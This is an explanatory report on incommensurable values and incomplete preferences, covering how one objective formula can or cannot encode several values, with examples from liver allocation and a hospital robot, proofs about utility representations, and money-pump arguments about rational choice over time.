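# Single-formula objectives, incommensurable values and the failures of incomplete specifications

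## Values without a common measure and what it means to specify an objective

An AI system that acts in the world usually works towards an objective its designers have written in a formal language. The objective may be a reward function, which gives a number for each step the system takes, or a formula of temporal logic, which is a statement about a whole course of behaviour, such as "always keep a safe distance". The people the system serves mostly care about several things at once, and designers usually combine these into a single number to optimise. In a self-driving car, for example, the planning software compares candidate paths at every time step and selects the one with the lowest cost, which is a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use. Engineers set the weights by trying them out in test scenarios. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025)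 points out that nobody claims the weights express a defensible ethical judgment.

Engineers use the term scalarisation for combining several objectives into one number, usually by a weighted sum. Philosophers have an older worry that some values may share no unit in which anyone could add them.

### What "incommensurable" means

The idea of incommensurability comes from Greek mathematics. The Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers expresses the diagonal of a square in terms of its side. The real numbers later put both lengths on one scale, so this example turned out not to be genuine. Aristotle applied the idea to values, and suggested that some might differ too much for any single unit, such as money, to measure them all. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, tells this history, counts six modern uses of the word and recommends the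 one on which two values are incommensurable if no cardinal scale measures both. A cardinal scale has units, such as metres or degrees, that measure how much more of something there is. If no such scale measures both pleasure and fairness, nobody can truthfully claim that fairness is worth 20 units more than pleasure, and there is no general rate of exchange between them.

Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas who made value pluralism well known, used "incommensurable" in a different sense. Value pluralism is the view that there are several fundamental values, none of which is just a form of another, and that they can conflict. According to Chang, Berlin meant that people cannot fully realise all of these values together. Punishing someone may be just when forgiving them would be merciful, and someone who learns of a spouse's infidelity may gain knowledge and lose happiness. A political ideology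 built around one value will therefore sacrifice others. Values could conflict in this way even if each had a price in dollars, since people with a limited budget still have to choose between goods that have prices.

Two options can be ranked even when the values they embody have no common unit. Chang gives an example in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*. Even if no unit measures both justice and mercy, a state policy of proportional punishment, which is just, is plainly better as a contribution to the state's political legitimacy than a meter maid's merciful decision not to write someone a parking ticket. The comparison specifies legitimacy because, on Chang's account, one thing is always better than another in some respect, never just better. However, if two options cannot be compared at all, no unit measures them both.

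Authors use "incommensurable" in different senses, which causes some confusion. In its 2021 revision, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) encouraged writers to reserve the word for the lack of a cardinal scale. The entry's latest revision, by Andersson and Hsieh (2025), applies it to cases where neither of two things is better and they are not equally good. Wang also uses it that way, and insists that incommensurability is a relation among options, not objectives. From here on, this report follows Chang's recommendation and uses "incommensurable" for values that lack a common unit. Two options form an *unranked pair* if neither is better and they are not equally good. Such a pair violates *Completeness*, the axiom of decision theory that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good.

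### Sartre's student and the donated liver

The standard example of a choice between options that seem to have no ranking comes from Sartre's lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946). A pupil asked Sartre whether to stay with his mother or join the Free French Forces in England to avenge his elder brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. The pupil's father leaned towards collaboration with the Germans, and his mother lived alone with the pupil and had no other consolation. Staying would certainly help her, while leaving might help a whole nation or nobody, since he could end up stuck in a Spanish camp or filling in forms in an office.

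Sartre found that the Christian command to love one's neighbour does not settle whether the neighbour is the mother or the patriot. Kant's rule against treating people merely as means does not settle the choice either, because the student risks treating the fighters as means if he stays and his mother as a means if he goes. The student could not rely on the strength of his feelings, because only staying would prove that he loved his mother enough to stay. Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose, and that no rule of general morality could show him what to do.

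The story is somewhat unclear evidence for unranked options because the student does not know what will come of leaving, and ignorance alone can make a choice hard. Wang therefore supposes that the student has good estimates of both outcomes and still finds neither option better. If the two options were exactly equal, a slightly larger contribution to the war would decide the choice, but here it does not (philosophers call this the small-improvement test). A minority of philosophers hold that even then one option is better and the student does not know which. The term "unranked pair" is meant to be neutral about such explanations.

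Liver transplantation raises a similar conflict, and allocation already relies heavily on formulas. Demand for livers far exceeds supply, and Goldberg, a physician at the University of Miami, lists utility, equity and priority for the sickest as the core principles for allocating them. American policy measures urgency with the MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which uses laboratory values to estimate how likely a patient is to die without a transplant (Adler and Axelrod, 2016). If urgency were all that mattered, each liver would go to the patient with the highest score in the country. That would reduce regional disparities in access, but livers would travel further, at greater cost and with more risk of damage in transit.

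Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, simulated many ways of striking the balance, using registry data from 2010 and 2011 and averaging 20 runs for each. One of their schemes first makes offers to a small top-priority group near the donor hospital and then orders everyone else by a single score:

priority = urgency score − λ × distance to the donor hospital

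Suppose one invented candidate has an urgency score of 35 and is 500 nautical miles away, while another has a score of 28 and is 50 nautical miles away. With λ = 0.01, their priorities are 30 and 27.5, so the sicker patient gets the offer. Raising λ to 0.02 changes the priorities to 25 and 27, so the nearer patient gets it instead. Setting λ to zero gives national sharing by urgency alone. λ is a *trade-off rate*, the amount of one good that makes up for losing a unit of another under a given specification, and no medical measurement determines what it should be.

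Wang describes how Bertsimas and colleagues simulated seven schemes across hundreds of settings and recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance and the distribution of transplants across levels of severity. Some policies can be discarded because they are dominated, meaning that another policy does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. The rest form the *Pareto frontier*, where improving on one measure means doing worse on another. The researchers left policymakers to choose among the several policies on the frontier.

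Eliminating dominated policies is valuable in itself. In February 2020, the American transplant network switched to "acuity circles", a system that sets priority using three circles around each donor hospital (Wood, Kernodle and colleagues, 2021, *Heterogeneous Circles for Liver Allocation*). *Improving Broader Sharing to Address Geographic Inequity in Liver Transplantation* finds that this system has more refused offers, a lower benefit from transplants and about the same geographic equity as the previous policy. If that is right, the switch made two outcomes worse for very little gain. However, all such comparisons depend on the simulator. *Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation* notes that the standard American model predicts which organs patients will accept based on a period when livers were shared less broadly.

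One policy on the frontier can still be better than another. Wang gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Both options are on the frontier because the first brings no cake, but preventing the Holocaust is clearly better. Two frontier policies may also be exactly equal in value. Finding the frontier eliminates options by comparing them on each good separately, which doesn't determine how the remaining options compare overall.

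### Specifications, policies and trajectories

A smaller example, a hospital robot that carries blood samples to the laboratory, helps explain the remaining terms. The robot can take a short corridor past the beds, where it wakes patients, or a long, empty one. Some samples are urgent and some are routine.

A *policy* is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. This robot has four: always take the short corridor, always take the long one, take the short one only with urgent samples, or take it only with routine samples. A *trajectory* is one complete sequence of situations and actions, such as a day when the robot carried an urgent sample down the short corridor and then two routine ones down the long corridor. A *specification* is a formal object that defines which system behaviour is better, for instance "the lower the total delivery time, the better". A specification's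 *policy ordering* is the ranking of all policies that results from it.

The staff have their own ranking of the policies. Their first choice is to use the short corridor for urgent samples only. They rank "always short" second and "always long" third. Their last choice is the policy that wakes patients for routine samples but sends urgent ones by the long route. They can rank the policies without a unit that measures both sleep and speed, which again illustrates Chang's point.

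### Three meanings of "represent these values"

Suppose an engineer now offers to represent the staff's values by giving each policy a score. The offer could mean any of the following.

| Policy | Staff's ranking | Best option only | Whole ranking | Ranking with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor for urgent samples only | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Always short | 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Always long | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
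| Short corridor for routine samples only | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The least demanding meaning is that the top score goes to an acceptable best option. The other scores then matter only if the robot cannot reliably find that policy. Under the scores in the "best option only" column, a robot that could not follow the best policy would choose the one the staff like least, because that one has the next highest score.

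Reproducing the whole ranking prevents this, but it doesn't fix how much better one policy is than another, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a software update is equally likely to produce the best policy or "always long". Under the "whole ranking" scores, the update is worth (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 on average, the same as keeping "always short". But the staff may dread late results on urgent samples far more than they mind noise. Under the scores in the last column, which reflect that preference, the update is worth 5.5 on average and "always short" is worth 9, so the hospital should not install the update.

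People who disagree about whether one formula can capture several values often mean different things by "capture". An engineer who is satisfied with a weighted sum for a car probably means that the car ends up on an acceptable path. Wang's claim is about the whole ranking, including pairs of options that have no order. He argues that no weighted sum can accommodate such pairs, because a single overall score presupposes Completeness. Chang also doubts that we can measure how far apart options are. She writes that incommensurable values undermine expected utility theory and cost–benefit analysis, since both presuppose cardinal measurement, and that at best the two survive as crude heuristics. A decision theorist might reply that these distances come from people's preferences between gambles and need no unit of value. The engineer, Wang and Chang could all be right, and a proof about one meaning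 need not apply to another.

### Proxies and incomplete objectives

Designers rarely write down the full ordering they have in mind. They write down something they can measure, and the system optimises that. A *proxy* is the objective that a system actually optimises, standing in for what its designers want. The quality of the stand-in can matter as much as the trade-off rate. MELD is itself a stand-in for a patient's risk of death, and Bertsimas and colleagues report that when they replaced it with a machine-learned score of their own, under the 11-district distribution policy then in force, simulated deaths fell by 418 a year on average. (The team was testing its own product, in simulation, so the exact figure deserves some caution.)

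*Under-specification* is one of two terms for how a written objective departs from the intended one. It means that a specification omits something its designers care about, so that behaviours they rank differently count as equal. Suppose the hospital gives the robot the rule "always take the short corridor with an urgent sample". The staff's favourite policy and "always short" both satisfy it. The two policies count as equal under the rule, although the staff prefer the first, because the rule leaves out the patients' sleep.

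*Misspecification* is the broader term, covering any specification that ranks behaviours differently from its designers, whether through an omission or an error. "Minimise total delivery time" also leaves out sleep, and the result is worse than a tie because "always short" ranks first. Adding a penalty for each woken patient may not fix this. If the penalty is worth only one second of delivery time, "always short" probably still ranks first, because the specification now includes every value but uses the wrong trade-off rate.

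This leaves two questions, which discussions of AI objectives often treat as one. The first is whether people can write several values down in one formula, and in which of the three meanings. The second is what happens when a system optimises a formula that lacks one of the values or sets the wrong rate between them. Answering one question does not answer the other. The staff's ranking of the robot's policies fits easily into a single number, as the table shows, but a robot built to minimise delivery time would still wake the patients. Conversely, Wang describes a traveller who finds neither Lisbon nor Barcelona better for a holiday, but does not find them equal either. If Wang is right about scores, a booking program that maximises one cannot record that fact, but it would make no mistake by sending the traveller to either city.

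## Why one number cannot record that two options are neither better nor equal

No formula can produce a score that records Lisbon and Barcelona as an unranked pair for a traveller. The proof is short and uses the small-improvement test from the story of Sartre's student.

### The small-improvement test as a proof

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and improving the legal career slightly, say with a little more pay, does not make it seem better than the musical one. Chang later named the reasoning from such cases the Small Improvement Argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Duncan Luce presented an older version, about preferences, in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

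To turn the test into a proof, call the options Law, Music and Law+, where Law+ is the improved legal career. A function u records a ranking if it gives one option a higher number than another exactly when that option is better. Suppose some u records the judgments in Raz's example. Neither Law nor Music is better, so neither has the higher number, and

u(Law) = u(Music).

Law+ is better than Law, so

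u(Law+) > u(Law) = u(Music).

But then u ranks Law+ above Music, and in the example Law+ is not better than Music. So no such u exists.

The proof holds whether u is a weighted sum, a product or the output of a neural network, because it uses only the fact that either two real numbers are equal or one is larger. It also holds for any improvement, however small.

The proof takes the three judgments as given, and some philosophers reject them. Others accept them but draw a different conclusion. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) shows that someone who assumes Completeness can use the same kind of case to argue against transitivity, the principle that if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. On that view, Law and Music are equal, and Law+ is better than Law but not better than Music. A single number still can't record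 these judgments, because any ranking that a utility function records must be both complete and transitive (Leonetti 2022, *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*).

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes

The best-known argument for giving a rational agent a single number to maximise is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. It concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The theorem has four axioms:

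- **Completeness.** No two lotteries are unranked.
- **Transitivity.** If p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- **Continuity.** If a series of lotteries gets closer and closer to p, and every one of them is at least as good as q, then p is at least as good as q.
- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change how they compare.

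A ranking satisfies all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function u such that one lottery is at least as good as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

Independence is probably the least familiar axiom. It implies that if a job in law is better than a job in teaching, then a coin toss between law and music is better than a coin toss between teaching and music. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, find the axiom plausible when the mixing is done by chance, but not for mixtures in general. For example, few people's tastes in mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar would satisfy it.

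The person choosing between law and music violates Completeness but can satisfy the other three axioms. Combining each option with the same chance of a third doesn't make them comparable, because Independence works in both directions. If law and music are unranked, so are a coin toss between law and teaching and a coin toss between music and teaching.

The founders of expected utility theory doubted Completeness themselves. McCarthy and colleagues quote von Neumann and Morgenstern as saying it is "very dubious" whether treating the axiom as valid is appropriate. Robert Aumann, who in 1962 gave the first systematic treatment of expected utility without Completeness, thought that real people violate all the axioms, but Completeness was the only one he also found hard to accept as a standard for how people should choose.

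### Absolute priority

A complete ranking can also lack a utility function. A car maker might rank designs by safety and consider comfort only when two designs are equally safe. Economists call such a ranking lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. The ranking is transitive, and it is complete because, of any two designs, either one is safer, or they are equally safe and one is more comfortable, or they are the same in both respects. Yet Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued function can represent such a ranking when safety and comfort both vary continuously.

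The economist Mark Dean gives a short proof in his lecture notes *Utility Maximization 2*. Suppose a suitable u exists, and consider just two levels of comfort, 1 and 2.

1. At every safety level s, the more comfortable design is better, so u(s, 2) > u(s, 1). The two numbers mark out an interval on the number line.
2. If t is a higher safety level than s, even the less comfortable design at t beats the more comfortable one at s, so u(t, 1) > u(s, 2). The interval for t therefore lies entirely above the interval for s.
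3. Every interval contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. Since the intervals do not overlap, every safety level has a fraction of its own.
4. Fractions can be put in a list, with a first, a second, a third and so on. The real numbers cannot, so there are more safety levels than fractions. This is a contradiction, and u cannot exist.

The argument uses only two levels of comfort, so the trouble comes from the good with priority, safety, varying continuously.

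The problem does not arise for finite sets of options, because one can sort them from worst to best and number them. Dean extends this to any set whose members can be listed. He numbers the options one at a time, which works because there is always another number between any two. Suppose the car maker measures safety to two decimal places and comfort on a scale from 0 to 10. In a weighted sum where comfort has a weight of 1, safety has absolute priority if its weight is more than 1,000, because a safety gain of 0.01 then outweighs 10 points of comfort. With safety measured to six decimal places, the weight has to exceed 10 million. The required weight grows without limit as the measurements get finer, and no weight is large enough for a continuous scale.

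Computers store only finitely many values, so a single number can record an absolute priority on any actual machine. Debreu's example is therefore less of an obstacle in practice than an unranked pair, which rules out a single number even when there are only three options.

The continuity axiom fails here. Designs with safety levels of 5.1, 5.01, 5.001 and so on, all with comfort 0, are better than a design with safety 5 and comfort 3, but the design they approach, with safety 5 and comfort 0, is worse. Dean also shows that when options are bundles of continuously varying goods, a complete, transitive and continuous ranking has a utility function.

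Authors sometimes forget the continuity condition. *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* criticises the finance scholars Fama and Miller for asserting that comparability and transitivity are enough for a utility function to exist. Wang also writes that a consumer with complete and transitive preferences over apples and oranges has a utility function. This is true if the shop sells only whole fruit, because the possible bundles can be listed, but it may be false if the consumer can buy any fraction of an apple.

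A simple way to handle absolute priority is to keep several numbers and compare them in order. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* does this for lotteries, using a list of expected utilities in which later entries matter only if the earlier ones tie.

### Several values can fit into one number

A single number can record a ranking based on several values. The hospital staff in the earlier example cared about both sleep and speed, and one score recorded their whole ranking of the robot's policies. A single number cannot record the ranking if some pairs of options are unranked, or if one continuously varying good has absolute priority over another.

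*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that using a utility function for overall value effectively assumes that different values are always commensurable and that the resulting preferences are complete. The paper is right about completeness, as the proof from small improvements shows. Its claim about commensurability goes too far if "commensurable" means having a common unit, because a function can record a ranking without one.

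In their own example, someone has to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. If this person finds the options neither equal nor one better than the other, no utility function records their preferences. But another person who cares about the same two values might rank every such pair. As long as neither value has absolute priority, a single number could probably record that person's ranking.

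### Using a set of utilities

Aumann dealt with unranked pairs by keeping a single utility function but weakening its link to the ranking. If lottery p is better than q, the function gives p a higher expected utility, but p can also have a higher expected utility without being better. Maximising the function therefore never selects a lottery when a better one is available. However, Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that nobody can recover the original ranking from the function, because its numbers also put the unranked pairs in some order.

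A set of utility functions can record which options are unranked as well as which are better or equal. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved the central theorem in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*. Given the standard axioms without Completeness, there is a set of utility functions such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. The first lottery is better if its expected utility is also strictly higher on at least one function. Two lotteries are unranked if each has the higher expected utility on some function.

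Suppose the person choosing a career cares about security and creative satisfaction, and can score each on a scale of its own. The weight on security, w, can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and each weight gives a utility function:

u(option) = w × security + (1 − w) × creative satisfaction

This replaces a single trade-off rate with a range. A unit of security is worth between two-thirds and one and a half units of creative satisfaction. The table adds a fourth option, a legal career with more security and more creative work.

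| Option | Security | Creative satisfaction | Utility at w = 0.4 | Utility at w = 0.5 | Utility at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2 | 8 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Law | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Law+ | 8.5 | 2 | 4.6 | 5.25 | 5.9 |
| Creative law | 9 | 4 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 |

Creative law is better than Music because it has higher utility at every weight in the range. Checking the two ends is enough, since utility is linear in w. Comparing the goods separately would not have settled this, because Music offers more creative satisfaction. Law and Music are unranked because Music has higher utility at a weight of 0.4 and Law has higher utility at 0.6. Law+ is better than Law at every weight but is still unranked with Music, a pattern that no single number can record.

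If an engineer chooses the middle of the range, w = 0.5, Law and Music become equal and Law+ becomes better than Music, as that column shows. This is a function of Aumann's kind. It never puts a worse option above a better one, but it does not record that Law+ and Music were unranked.

Authors differ slightly on the definition of "better", and the difference matters at the edge of the range. If the security of the legal career rises to 11, its utility is 5.6 at w = 0.4, the same as Music's, and higher than Music's at every other weight in the range. The legal career is then better by Dubra and colleagues' definition. Evren gives conditions for a representation in which "better" means strictly higher on every function, and by that definition the two careers remain unranked.

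At a security level of 10.9, the legal career and Music are unranked on both definitions, so a tiny change can determine whether two options count as ranked. Someone still has to decide that the range ends at 0.4 rather than 0.39, and this choice may be as hard to justify as a single weight.

A set of utilities also ranks some puzzling gambles. The philosopher Caspar Hare, whose 2010 argument the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, considered a case like the following. Let Music+ be a career in music with creative satisfaction of 8.5 instead of 8. One gamble gives Law+ if a coin lands heads and Music+ if it lands tails. The other gives Music on heads and Law on tails. The first gamble has an expected utility of 5.25 at every weight in the range and the second has 5.0, so the first is better, even though the two results are unranked whichever way the coin lands. This agrees with Hare's view that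 one should take the small improvements.

Dubra and colleagues prove their theorem for outcomes that form a compact metric space, a technical condition that every finite set of outcomes meets. Leonetti proves a corresponding result for outcomes that can be listed, even if the list never ends, and shows that it can fail when there are too many to list. *A topological study for the existence of lower-semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utilities* (2024) cites a result by Evren and Ok that some set of functions records any transitive ranking, with or without gaps. But if a complete ranking has no utility function, as can happen with absolute priority, any set that records it must contain too many functions to list, according to *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024). For lotteries, no set of expected utilities can record absolute priority, because it violates a continuity condition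 that McCarthy and colleagues prove is necessary for any such set.

Sets of utilities can also be hard to use. In the career example, the two functions at w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 produce the same ranking as the whole range. But Evren warns that the set may have to be infinite even when there are only finitely many outcomes. Finding every option that nothing else beats is then like finding the Pareto frontier for infinitely many people.

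Leonetti notes that a set of utilities amounts to a unanimity rule, in which one option is at least as good as another if every member of a group ranks it at least as high. The weights from 0.4 to 0.6 could describe one person who has no ranking between law and music, or a couple who each have a complete ranking but disagree about how much security matters. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so an engineer given only the set cannot tell which one it describes.

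## Whether unranked options exist and whether a rational agent may have them

The small-improvement proof starts from someone's judgments about Law, Law+ and Music, and those judgments could be mistaken. Philosophers disagree about what explains them, and what a faithful specification would contain depends on which explanation is right.

### Rival accounts of the two careers

Joseph Raz took the judgments at face value. On his account, neither career is better, they are not equally good, and there is no further fact about how they compare. His account doesn't need to posit a ranking that even a well-informed person would miss, and it covers trivial choices as well as momentous ones. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells Aumann's example of someone who prefers cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is very likely, and prefers the lottery if coffee is unlikely. There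 need not be an exact probability at which the preference flips, so cocoa and the lottery could be unranked for a range of probabilities. If Raz is right, a faithful specification is incomplete, because it ranks Law+ above Law but ranks neither against Music.

Chang thinks this gives up on comparison too early. In her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), she argues that nothing of value is incomparable with anything else, because besides "better", "worse" and "equally good" there is a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Her best-known argument for parity starts with a legal career so miserable that Music is plainly better, and improves it a dollar at a time until it becomes Law. One extra dollar seems unlikely to turn two comparable careers into incomparable ones, so Law and Music must be comparable. If none of the three usual relations holds between them,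 a fourth one does. Luke Elson objects that the apparent fourth relation is a product of vagueness, and that the same reasoning by tiny steps would prove that no number of grains makes a heap.

*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) explains that, on Chang's view, people facing a hard choice can rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one of the options, which would make no sense if the options were incomparable. They can do so because committing to an option creates a new reason for it. A set of utility functions records that Law and Music are unranked, but not whether they are on a par. A specification faithful to Chang's view would need to include parity as a fourth relation, and presumably some way for a person to add a commitment later.

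For John Broome, the word "better" is vague. There is no exact number of hairs below which a man is bald, and in the same way it may be indeterminate whether Law is better than Music. This explains why nobody can say where the unranked region begins. It also fits the range of weights from 0.4 to 0.6 in the earlier example, if each weight is an acceptable way of making "better" precise. Raz could use the same range, but for him the ranking consists only of the comparisons that hold at every weight. On one common theory of vagueness, Broome can add that either one career is better or they are equally good, since that is true at every weight, even though it is not definitely true that Law is better, that Music is better, or that they are equal. If "better" is vague, the ends of the range should be vague too, so even limits like 0.4 and 0.6 are more precise than the values.

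On the ignorance account, a complete ranking exists but the chooser doesn't know it. This leaves ordinary decision theory intact and easily explains the small-improvement test, because someone who can't tell which of two careers is better still won't be able to tell if the pay in one rises slightly. The missing knowledge need not be about outcomes. Goodman's example is a donor who doesn't know whether saving a child's life matters more than protecting the oceans. Chang replies with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet where all that matters is how good they taste to the chooser, who has tried both. Adding whipped cream improves the pie but may not settle the choice. A defender of the ignorance account could answer that people misjudge their own enjoyment, but this becomes less convincing as the improvements that fail to settle the choice get larger.

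On this account, a faithful specification contains one unknown number. The true weight on security might be 0.47, for example, and designers could assign probabilities to the possible weights and revise them as evidence came in. On the other accounts discussed so far, no amount of evidence would narrow the range to a single value.

In *The Case for Comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020) defend complete rankings with an argument about language. They hold that if "at least as good as" applies to two things at all, then one of them is at least as good as the other, and that the same rule governs every comparative, including "at least as tall as" and "at least as funny as". They say that patterns of inference that seem plainly valid depend on this rule. In a companion paper, Dorr and colleagues note that linguists who study comparatives widely assume the rule, although many philosophers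 reject it.

One of Dorr and colleagues' arguments uses the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't. Suppose Law is only just a good career, Music is a good one too, and the two are unranked. If the pay in law falls slightly, so that Law no longer counts as good, the principle implies that Music is now better. But unranked pairs are supposed to stay unranked after small changes like this one. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) replies to the arguments from this principle and maintains that incomparability is possible. Even if Dorr and colleagues are right, their rule does not explain why the ranking of Law and Music is so hard to find. It is compatible with ignorance, in which case there is one right number, and with vagueness, in which case no number is definitely right.

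### The money pump

Whether an agent can rationally have gaps in its preferences is a separate question. A single choice causes no difficulty. The person offered Law, Law+ and Music can take either Law+ or Music, because no available option is ranked above either of them. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) concludes that small-improvement cases need not threaten rational choice, and arguably threaten it only if the underlying ranking is complete.

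Sequences of choices are more dangerous. Suppose the person holds an offer of Law+.

1. Someone offers to swap it for Music. Music is not worse than Law+, so the person may accept.
2. The same trader then offers Law in exchange for Music. Law is not worse than Music, so the person may accept again.

The person now has Law but could have kept Law+ for free. Philosophers call such a scheme a money pump and use it to argue that the preferences that led to the loss are irrational.

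Gustafsson accepts that this version is weak. The person might refuse the second swap, and the trader would then only have exchanged Music for Law+. A loss also counts against someone's preferences only if they knew in advance which swaps were coming, since it is not irrational to lose to a trader with better information.

He then argues that the first of the two swaps was the mistake. By the second, Law+ is gone and the person can choose only between Music and Law. He relies here on Decision-Tree Separability, his name for the principle that what it is rational to choose now does not depend on parts of the decision tree that the agent can no longer reach. He also holds that what an agent does after a choice can't make that choice rational or irrational, so the first swap was a mistake whatever the person did next. He draws from this a rule of precaution that an agent should not give up an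 option for a later choice that could leave them with a worse version of it and can't leave them with anything better.

An agent that follows this rule avoids the first pump, but Gustafsson designed a second one that exploits the rule. In a version with careers, the agent holds Law and knows that it will receive four offers in a fixed order. Law and Music remain unranked even with a fee of $100 or $200.

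| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law, minus $100 | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Law, minus $200 | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Music, no fee | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Music, minus $100 | Law, no fee |

The agent works out what to do by starting at the end.

- **At offer 4**, Music with a fee and Law without one are unranked, so the agent might choose either.
- **At offer 3**, refusing could lead to Music with a fee, which is worse than Music without one, and can't lead to anything better than Music. By the rule of precaution, the agent accepts.
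- **At offer 2**, the choice is therefore between Law minus $200 and Music. These are unranked, so the agent might choose either.
- **At offer 1**, refusing could lead to Law minus $200, which is worse than Law minus $100, and can't lead to anything better. By the rule of precaution, the agent accepts.

The agent pays $100 for a career it could have had for free by refusing every offer. Unlike in the first pump, Gustafsson's principles require each step towards the loss. The agent must know all the offers, predict its own later choices correctly and ignore options that are no longer available.

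Whether this works also affects the other three axioms of expected utility theory, because Gustafsson's arguments for them all assume Completeness. An agent with gaps in its preferences can therefore resist those arguments too. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* makes this point against writers on AI safety who claim that theorems prove an agent must maximise expected utility or else pursue dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention dominated strategies, and the Complete Class Theorem, which does, assumes Completeness and transitivity. The remaining support for the claim is the money pump, an argument whose premises one can deny.

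### Taking account of earlier choices

Thornley says the agent may consider what it has turned down. He proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option the agent has previously turned down. In the first pump, an agent that gave up Law+ for Music would then refuse Law.

The policy also defeats the second pump. An agent that refuses Music at offer 3 will not pay $100 for it at offer 4, so it ends up with Law. If it refused to pay $100 at offer 1, it will not pay $200 at offer 2 either. Refusing offer 1 can therefore lead only to Law or Music, with no fee in either case. Law is better than Law minus $100 and Music is not worse, so precaution now favours refusing.

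Thornley also shows that the policy never forces an agent with foresight and transitive preferences to act against a preference. Suppose that, after giving up Law+, the agent had to refuse Law and take a third career that it liked less than Law. By transitivity, it would also like that career less than Law+. Both possible results of giving up Law+ would then be worse than keeping it, so an agent with foresight would never have given it up.

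Gustafsson considered a similar idea, in which an agent sticks to a plan unless it prefers to abandon it. He grants that his argument would fail if rationality required this, but he doubts that it does. The agent planned not to pay for Music only because it could have had Music for free. At offer 4 it can no longer get Music for free, so that reason no longer applies and paying the fee isn't irrational.

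That may well be true, but it doesn't show that following the policy is irrational, and by Gustafsson's own account keeping Law at offer 4 isn't irrational either. An agent that is certain it will keep Law seems to risk nothing by refusing offer 3. Gustafsson insists that precaution applies even then, because he derives it without assuming anything about what the agent expects to do. This is hard to believe, and arguably a reason to doubt one of the principles he derives it from. Thornley is also asking a different question, whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, and for that purpose it's enough that an agent can avoid the loss without giving anything up.

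The weights from the earlier example help locate the mistake in the first pump. At a weight of 0.4 on security, Music is better than Law+, so swapping Law+ for Music seems acceptable. At 0.6, Law is better than Music, so swapping Music for Law seems acceptable too. But Law is not better than Law+ at any weight. The person loses by judging the two swaps at different weights. Gustafsson reports a case with this structure from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, who uses it to argue that a sequence of choices can be irrational even when no single choice in it is. Gustafsson replies that this verdict would be no use to the agent, who has to act at particular moments. A rule for choosing whole plans seems to meet that objection, since it applies at every moment.

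Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives such a rule. At each point, the agent considers the acceptable plans still available and picks one that none of the others previously beat. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. Bradley's *Pick the sugar* uses a puzzle about choosing between a scuba holiday and a safari, and also concludes that an agent with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time.

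Critics suspect that these agents avoid the loss by completing their preferences as they go. Someone who has swapped Law+ for Music and now refuses Law behaves just like someone who ranks Music above both. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern, and answers with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but either direction was acceptable at the start. Petersen also proves limits on how much an agent can complete its preferences in some cases where it isn't aware of the choices ahead. If no new options appear, it doesn't complete them any further. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that the rule moves all the trammelling to the first step.

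The commenter has a point about a single run. But over many fresh starts, the agent might choose Music over Law+ in one run and Law over Music in another, which no fixed ranking allows. An agent that picked a random weight between 0.4 and 0.6 at the start of each run and kept it throughout could produce the same pattern. An observer may therefore be unable to distinguish an agent with gaps in its ranking and a sensible planning rule from one whose complete ranking changes between runs.

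### Gambles between unranked options

Gambles raise a different problem for incomplete preferences, one that remembering past choices doesn't solve. Suppose a third career, teaching, scores 4.9 for both security and creative satisfaction. Its utility is 4.9 at every weight, while the utilities of Law and Music each range from 4.4 to 5.6, so teaching is unranked against both. A coin toss between Law and Music has an expected utility of 5.0 at every weight. The toss is therefore better than teaching, even though neither Law nor Music is better than teaching.

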